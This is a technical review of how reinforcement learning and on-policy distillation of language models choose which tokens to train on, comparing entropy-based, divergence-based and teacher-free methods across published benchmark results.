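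The experiments used a harder setting than RLVR. The model trains on test questions without the correct answers, and an answer is rewarded for matching the majority of its group. Under this reward, models can drift towards short answers that agree but are wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on one visual mathematics test and Qwen3-1.7B on two competition sets, average accuracy was 35.34 when training on all tokens, 36.94 with the top 20% and 38.58 with Otsu's threshold. About two thirds of the gap between the top 20% and Otsu's threshold comes from a single additional AIME problem. A penalty that kept entropy at the selected tokens within a band raised the average to 42.17, so controlling entropy at these tokens helped more than changing how to choose them.

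### Which comparisons are fair

The table compares the methods with full training and the 20% rule. Scores are comparable only within a row, because each study used its own tests. The HICRA averages are calculated from its six text benchmarks.

| Study and method | Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues, HICRA | Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.6 | not trained | 48.7 |
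| Wang, Xu and colleagues, HICRA | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.7 | not trained | 74.7 |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues, HICRA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.5 | not trained | 23.0 |
| Lv and colleagues, low-probability method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | 11.83 |
| Lv and colleagues, low-probability method | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | 18.32 |
| Lv and colleagues, low-probability method | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | 28.87 |
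| Lv and colleagues, RSI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | 14.25 |
| Lv and colleagues, RSI | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | 21.83 |
| Lv and colleagues, RSI | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | 31.24 |
| Feng and colleagues, ICT | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.52 | 8.26 | 10.95 |
| Feng and colleagues, ICT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.22 | 18.66 | 21.93 |
| Feng and colleagues, ICT | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.40 | 37.53 | 42.99 |
| Wu, George and colleagues, Otsu's threshold | Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-1.7B | 35.34 | 36.94 | 38.58 |

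The runs in each row start from the same model and use the same training data, but the comparisons are not entirely fair to the 20% rule, which had brought clear gains only in larger models that wrote much longer answers. Lv and colleagues used the rule with GRPO instead of DAPO and set a limit of 4,096 tokens, and their models' answers averaged little more than a thousand. Feng and colleagues allowed at most 2,048 tokens, and only 512 on GSM8K. Short answers to easier questions may contain fewer of the choices that an entropy mask is meant to find.

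RSI and ICT were also tuned more than the entropy rule. Lv and colleagues tried three upper bounds for RSI and reported the one that scored best on the same tests, but they used only one setting for the entropy rule. If three runs differ only by chance, picking the best raises the expected score by 0.85 standard deviations. Feng and colleagues tried three selection ratios for ICT and kept the entropy rule at 20%. Otsu's method has no percentage to tune, so unequal tuning is less of a concern in the SPINE comparison.

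Feng and colleagues average over five seeds but don't report the spread, and concede that results on small tests such as AIME can vary a lot. Lv and colleagues use a single fixed seed, as do Wu, George and colleagues. Wang, Xu and colleagues report single scores without error bars. They also change the weights as little as Meng and colleagues, who found that two opposite weightings helped equally.

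Of the two studies that trained Qwen2.5-7B with the 20% rule, one found that it beat GRPO by 0.8 points and the other that it trailed by 1.9. Most of the gap in the second study came from GSM8K, where the untrained model scored 67.66, GRPO reached 84.70 and the entropy rule reached only 70.32. Wang, Yu and colleagues saw nothing like this in a model of similar size, and neither did the groups that repeated their comparison. The second study's entropy run probably had a set-up problem, so ICT's 5.5-point lead over it is weak evidence about which tokens are worth training on.

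## Choosing tokens when a student model learns from a teacher

All the tokens of an RLVR answer share one reward, so methods such as the 20% rule have to guess which of them deserve the credit. On-policy distillation gives every token a target of its own. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually larger or better trained, reads it and computes a probability for each token. The advantage of a token is the gap between the two log-probabilities:

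$$A_t = \log P_T(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log P_S(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $P_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $P_S$ the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.79 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the advantage is +1.25.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares the teacher to a chess engine that grades every move the student makes. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won, and SFT on a teacher's fixed responses is like watching a grandmaster in positions that a beginner never reaches. The denser feedback from the teacher saves computation. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team in which a model's AIME'24 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning,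 and from 55.0% to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

The advantage measures agreement with the teacher in context, not correctness. In one example, a student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that opened the misleading phrases, but it did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the preceding text.

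The advantage, averaged over the tokens that the student could sample, equals $-\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, P_T)$, so this average is never positive. This divergence, with the student's distribution first, is called reverse KL. Some methods compute it over the whole vocabulary at each position, and others estimate it from the sampled token alone. With either method, researchers can choose tokens by how much the student differs from the teacher as well as by how uncertain the student is.

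### Four groups of tokens

*TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens by student entropy and by the reverse KL between student and teacher. The first and third examples in the table come from the paper's training data, and the other two are invented.

| Student | Teacher | Example | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncertain | disagrees | student favours "off" (54%), teacher "written" (40%) or "increased" (36%) | correct an error or firm up weak knowledge |
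| uncertain | agrees | both divide their probability between "thus" and "so" | stabilise the prediction |
| confident | disagrees | student gives "k" 99.8%, teacher gives "2" 50% and "k" 30% | correct a confident mistake |
| confident | agrees | both complete "equa" with "tion" | almost none |

The student confidently agrees with the teacher on 40% to 47% of tokens and confidently disagrees on only 3% to 15%. The two groups of tokens on which it is uncertain together make up 40% to 52%.

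Xu and colleagues first selected tokens by student entropy alone, with each token's chance of selection proportional to its entropy. They trained three students on math problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. The last column shows a separate experiment that kept only the strongest confident disagreements.

| Student and teacher | All tokens | 50% by entropy | 20% by entropy | 10% by entropy | 10%, confident disagreements |
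|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B from Qwen3-8B | 76.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B from Llama-3.3-70B | 71.0 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B from Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

Training on half of the tokens matched or beat training on all of them. It also cut peak memory for the first student from 72.0 to 38.1 gigabytes, probably because the program doesn't compare two distributions over the whole vocabulary at the dropped positions. Keeping fewer tokens was less reliable: counting the two AIME competitions as well, the students did worse than with full training in four of nine comparisons with 20% of the tokens and in five of nine with 10%. Llama was an exception on MATH-500, where training on just 10% of the tokens beat full training.

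### Confident mistakes

Xu and colleagues look for tokens where the student is confident but disagrees with the teacher. They score each position by multiplying the divergence between the two models by one minus the student's rescaled entropy. When trained on 10% of tokens chosen this way, all three students scored within about a point of training on all tokens on MATH-500. On travel-planning tasks, where a single wrong commitment such as booking a closed venue can ruin the plan, training on 20% of tokens worked better than training on all of them. The share of personal constraints that a small Qwen3 student satisfied rose from 11.7% to 12.6% with one teacher, and from 12.8% to 13.6% with a larger one.

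Entropy cannot pick out these tokens because it depends only on the student's predictions. If the student gives one token a probability of 0.998 and another 0.002, its entropy is 0.014 nats whether the teacher gives the first token 0.999 or 0.3. Any rule that ranks tokens by student entropy therefore treats a confident mistake the same as a word ending that both models predict with high confidence. Xu and colleagues prove this for every score that is zero at zero entropy and never falls as entropy rises.

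It is less clear why the student learns so much from these tokens. Xu and colleagues argue that the tokens carry a large gradient, but they derive this for forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P_T \,\|\, P_S)$, and train with reverse KL. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002 and the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the gradient on the first token's logit is 0.70 under forward KL and only 0.014 under reverse KL. When the student trains on all tokens, corrections from uncertain positions may outweigh ones this small. If the student trained only on tokens where it confidently disagrees with the teacher, the optimiser would scale these small corrections up.

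The tables don't give the students' scores before distillation, so we can't tell what share of full training's improvement a method keeps when it "nearly matches full training". The range of scores may be narrow, since the Qwen3 student reached 72.3 on MATH-500 even when trained on the half of the tokens that the combined score described below ranks *lowest*. The experiments also don't test a random 10% of tokens, which did surprisingly well in several of the reinforcement-learning studies.

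Xu and colleagues also tested ranking by divergence alone, which reached 74.3 on MATH-500 with 10% of the tokens, against 76.1 for their rule. They credit the difference to their rule's requirement that the student be confident. But their rule ranks tokens by forward KL and the comparison ranks them by reverse KL, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that requirement.

When the student is confident and the teacher disagrees, the teacher may not be able to correct the mistake. In one of the published examples, the student has to add 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4 and writes 190. The marked token is the final 0, to which the student gives a probability of 91%, while the teacher prefers a 6. The correct sum is 200, so once the student had written "19", no last digit could make the answer right. The teacher's 6 would give 196, which is the subtotal before adding the final 4.

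The method that Xu and colleagues recommend combines both measures. With entropy $\hat h$ and divergence $\hat\delta$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

$$s = 1 - (1-\hat h)(1-\hat\delta).$$

The combined score is 0.62 for a token with an entropy of 0.05 and a divergence of 0.6, and also for one with the values reversed. Training on the 20% of tokens with the highest combined scores raised MATH-500 accuracy by 3.5 points on Qwen3, 0.6 on Llama and 1.8 on Qwen2.5, compared with sampling tokens at random according to their entropy. Part of the gain may come from always keeping the top-ranked tokens instead of sampling. The combined score had no consistent advantage over entropy on the planning tasks.

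### Decisions and the evidence for them

Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Evidence*, start from the same blind spot and give it an interpretation. A student may write "Let us try factoring" at the right moment and then factor wrongly. They call the uncertain choice of method a decision and the intermediate steps that support it evidence, and they argue that entropy finds only the decisions. Their method, DEAR, selects tokens in four steps:

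1. It marks the 20% of tokens with the highest student entropy as decisions.
2. It compares the student's last-layer representation at every other token with those at the decisions. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and each token keeps its highest value.
3. It multiplies this similarity by one plus the size of the token's advantage, with both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within the answer.
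4. It trains on the decisions and on the top-scoring 20% of the remaining tokens, about 36% of the answer in total.

The second step is meant to exclude disagreements over style and errors that follow from earlier ones. A token with a similarity of 0.9 and a rescaled advantage of 0.1 scores 0.99, while one with 0.4 and 1.0 scores 0.80. Similarity therefore counts for more than disagreement, and DEAR can select tokens as evidence even when the two models already agree on them.

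It is doubtful that similarity identifies supporting steps. Xiao and colleagues point out that nearly identical last-layer representations produce nearly identical next-token distributions. If so, the tokens most similar to an uncertain decision should also be uncertain, but supporting steps are supposed to be where the student is confident. Their analysis does show that most of the valuable tokens DEAR adds have low entropy and high divergence, so the score finds some of the tokens it is meant to find. They sort tokens into types with word lists and concede that intervening on individual positions would give a firmer basis.

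The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student and teacher | All tokens | Decisions only | Decisions and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B from Qwen2.5-14B | 18.33 | 18.82 | 20.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B from Qwen3-4B | 21.09 | 20.01 | 21.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B from Qwen3-4B | 47.44 | 48.22 | 49.06 |

Adding the evidence tokens improved all three students' scores by 0.8 to 1.5 points over using decisions alone. The first student's often-quoted gain of 2.5 points on AIME 2024 is the difference between 5 and 11 correct answers in 240 attempts, and the second student did slightly worse than full training on the same test. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, DEAR raised the student's score from 53.36 to 57.05, while full distillation lowered it to 51.31. More than a third of DEAR's advantage over full distillation therefore comes from avoiding that drop.

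In an ablation on the first student, choosing the extra tokens by similarity alone gave 19.65 and choosing them by disagreement alone gave 19.36. Most of the improvement over full training therefore doesn't depend on linking evidence to decisions. Xiao and colleagues did not test randomly chosen extra tokens.

They also report that DEAR's tokens carry 75.8% of the "gradient mass", measured by the size of the advantage, compared with 39.1% for entropy selection. But the gradient on a sampled token's own logit is $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $p$ is the token's probability. This is small where the student is confident, even if the teacher strongly disagrees. The 75.8% therefore reflects where the two models differ, but overstates how strongly training pushes the student at those tokens.

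### Positions where the teacher is uncertain

A teacher's uncertainty may also be worth learning. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher with a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter student on AIME problems. The teacher's entropy was at least 1 nat at 18.5% of the positions in its own answers, compared with 6.8% for the student.

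They attribute the problem to reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability. Suppose the teacher is evenly split between two tokens and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The second token then contributes little to reverse KL. The divergence is 0.64 nats, and the gradient on each logit has magnitude 0.045. Forward KL weights the tokens by the teacher's probabilities, which raises the divergence to 1.61 nats and the gradient magnitude to 0.49. Both divergences are zero when the distributions match, so the choice matters most for a student that cannot fully match the teacher or stops training before it does.

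Jin, Min and colleagues therefore keep reverse KL at every token and add forward KL where the teacher's entropy $H^T_t$ exceeds 0.8 nats:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathcal{L}^{\text{reverse}}_t + \mathbb{I}[H^T_t > 0.8]\;\mathrm{KL}(P_T \,\|\, P_S).$$

The second term is computed over the teacher's 16 most probable tokens and applies at roughly 15% to 20% of positions. Unlike with a loss mask, every position stays in the loss, and selection only decides which ones also get the second term.

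Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points for students of three sizes. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4 points for the smallest student, 2.4 for the middle one and 5.1 for the largest. This pattern fits the explanation, since a student that keeps several continuations open should gain more from repeated attempts.

They also ran a random control, which many other studies lack. The averages below cover the four benchmarks on which they tested all these versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter student.

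| Addition to reverse KL | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.35 |
| Bonus for student entropy | 30.18 |
| Forward KL at every position | 30.18 |
| Forward KL at a random 20% | 29.39 |
| Forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 31.72 |

Where the extra term was applied mattered more than whether one was used. The entropy bonus kept the student about as uncertain as the proposed method did but did not improve results, so high average entropy is not enough by itself. This also weakens the idea that exploration explains the 20% rule. However, the differences are small and the table has no error bars.

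Xu and colleagues take the opposite view and call teacher entropy uninformative, because it averaged only 0.031 for their Qwen3 teacher. The two findings may be compatible. Xu and colleagues divide student entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If they did the same for the teacher, 0.031 corresponds to about 0.37 nats, and a teacher with that average could still be uncertain at many positions. Their teacher had also gone through reinforcement learning, which can make a model more certain.

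*SEAD* (2026) uses the entropy of both the student and the teacher. It drops tokens where both are confident, applies reverse KL where only the student is uncertain, and trains the student to cover the teacher's options where both are uncertain. About 20% of tokens remain active. As described, this rule would also drop tokens where the two models are confident in different answers.

The student's drop in entropy may come mostly from tokens on which it nearly agrees with the teacher, rather than from the uncertain positions. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) tracked the student's entropy over actual training steps and found that these tokens accounted for most of the drop. Each had a tiny effect, but there were a great many of them.

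### Improvement without a teacher

All these methods assume that the student improves because of information it gets from the teacher. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, question that assumption. They used Qwen3-1.7B as the student and first checked the teacher's advantages on the tokens of the final answer, which a program can verify. A teacher with 4 billion parameters gave the wrong sign in 30.6% of cases, penalising correct answers or rewarding incorrect ones. A teacher with 235 billion parameters gave the wrong sign in 50.6% of cases, because it penalised almost every answer.

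Students trained only on the answers with wrong signs improved about as much as students trained only on the others. A wrong sign is weaker evidence against the teacher than it seems. As the frying-pan example shows, a good teacher may accept a wrong final answer that follows from earlier mistakes. When both models are nearly certain, the sign can also depend on a tiny difference in probability. An answer with a wrong sign at the end may still contain thousands of useful advantages on earlier tokens.

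In Ding and Zhang's next experiments, about half of all tokens had an advantage of practically zero. Training only on the tokens with the highest student probabilities brought no noticeable improvement, while training on the 20% with the lowest probabilities matched full distillation. They then removed the teacher and gave each of these unlikely tokens the same advantage of −0.5. The student still improved steadily and did about as well as with the teacher, but training collapsed when the fixed advantage was +0.2.

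A constant advantage contains no information about which token is better. If it applied to every token $k$ that the student could sample at a position, the average update there would be zero:

$$\sum_k p_k\, c\, \nabla \log p_k = c\, \nabla \sum_k p_k = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The learning signal must therefore come from the selection. Penalising only the unlikely tokens moves probability from them to the likelier ones, so the student becomes less prone to stray into continuations that it already considered poor.

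Ding and Zhang went on to scale the penalty by entropy. Their method, On-Policy Self-Adaptation (OPSA), assigns each of the selected tokens the advantage

$$A_t = -\frac{1}{2} - \frac{H_t - H_{\min}}{2\,(H_{\max} - H_{\min})},$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies among the selected tokens of the answer. The penalty runs from 0.5 at the most confident of these positions to 1 at the most uncertain. On AIME'24, this version reached 50.0% during training, against 35.1% for ordinary distillation. Reversing the scale, so that confident positions got the larger penalty, ended slightly below the constant.

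Ding and Zhang attribute the benefit to OPSA spreading probability more evenly among the leading tokens at uncertain positions. The formula above casts some doubt on this. Where all the leading tokens fall into the selected fifth, their penalties cancel on average for small steps. Scaling by entropy doesn't change this, since entropy is the same for every token at a position. But the uncertain positions do matter. When they left out those where a word such as "wait", "but" or "perhaps" was among the five most likely tokens, most of the gain in accuracy and in answer length disappeared.

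The final comparison averages accuracy over three mathematics competitions.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Thinking mode off, before training | 9.62 |
| Thinking mode off, on-policy distillation | 22.15 |
| Thinking mode off, GRPO | 24.79 |
| Thinking mode off, OPSA | 35.83 |
| Thinking mode on, before training | 35.24 |
| Thinking mode on, after OPSA | 40.71 |

Qwen3 has a thinking mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and Ding and Zhang trained it with that mode switched off. OPSA raised the student's performance almost exactly to that of the original model with the mode on, and its AIME'24 answers grew from about 4,500 to 23,200 tokens. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from recovering a way of reasoning that the model had learned in earlier training. OPSA also added about 5 points to a thinking version of Olmo3, another open model, so recovery doesn't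 explain the whole effect. Ding and Zhang tested models of up to 9 billion parameters and expect less benefit for models whose distributions are already very sharp.

### What the teacher adds

These results weaken the inference that, because training on certain tokens works, those tokens carry the teacher's information. A student may improve when trained on uncertain or unlikely tokens because the update makes it write longer and more careful answers, and a teacher's advantages may be just one way of producing that update. This objection applies most to the studies that select tokens by entropy, since OPSA works on much the same positions without a teacher.

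Teachers may still be useful. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation succeeds only if the teacher offers capabilities that the student did not encounter in its own training, and that in successful runs the two models increasingly agree on high-probability tokens. A student that only has to recover its own long reasoning is therefore a poor test of whether distillation transfers new knowledge. In *DOPD* (2026), where the teacher sees information that the student lacks, training only on tokens that the teacher finds likely and the student unlikely scored 4.6 points higher than treating all tokens equally. A uniform penalty on unlikely tokens would have lowered the probability of those tokens when training should raise it.

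Confident mistakes are the best candidates for tokens that carry the teacher's information, because they can't be identified from the student's own distribution. This is compatible with the finding that the student learns nothing from high-probability tokens, because the two experiments select different things. In the earlier example, the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002, and the teacher prefers the second. When the student samples the likely token, the gradient on its logit is only 0.0024. When it samples the other, which happens rarely, the gradient is about 5.8, and these rare cases account for five sixths of the average correction. Ding and Zhang select sampled tokens by their probability, so their high-probability runs exclude the rare cases. Xu and colleagues compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary, which keeps the full correction.

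A useful target can thus produce a very noisy update when the method uses only one sampled token. To account for this, *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) estimates the strength of the teacher's correction relative to its sampling noise at each position, then combines that ratio with scores such as entropy or the *TIP* score. In several settings in mathematics and medicine, students trained on 1% or even 0.1% of the tokens matched or beat full distillation.

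Budgets that small would make a more direct test practical. One could train two copies of a student on the same set of confident mistakes, one with the teacher's targets and the other with the same negative advantage for every token. If the first copy did clearly better, the difference would have to come from the teacher's predictions at those positions. None of these studies reports such a comparison.
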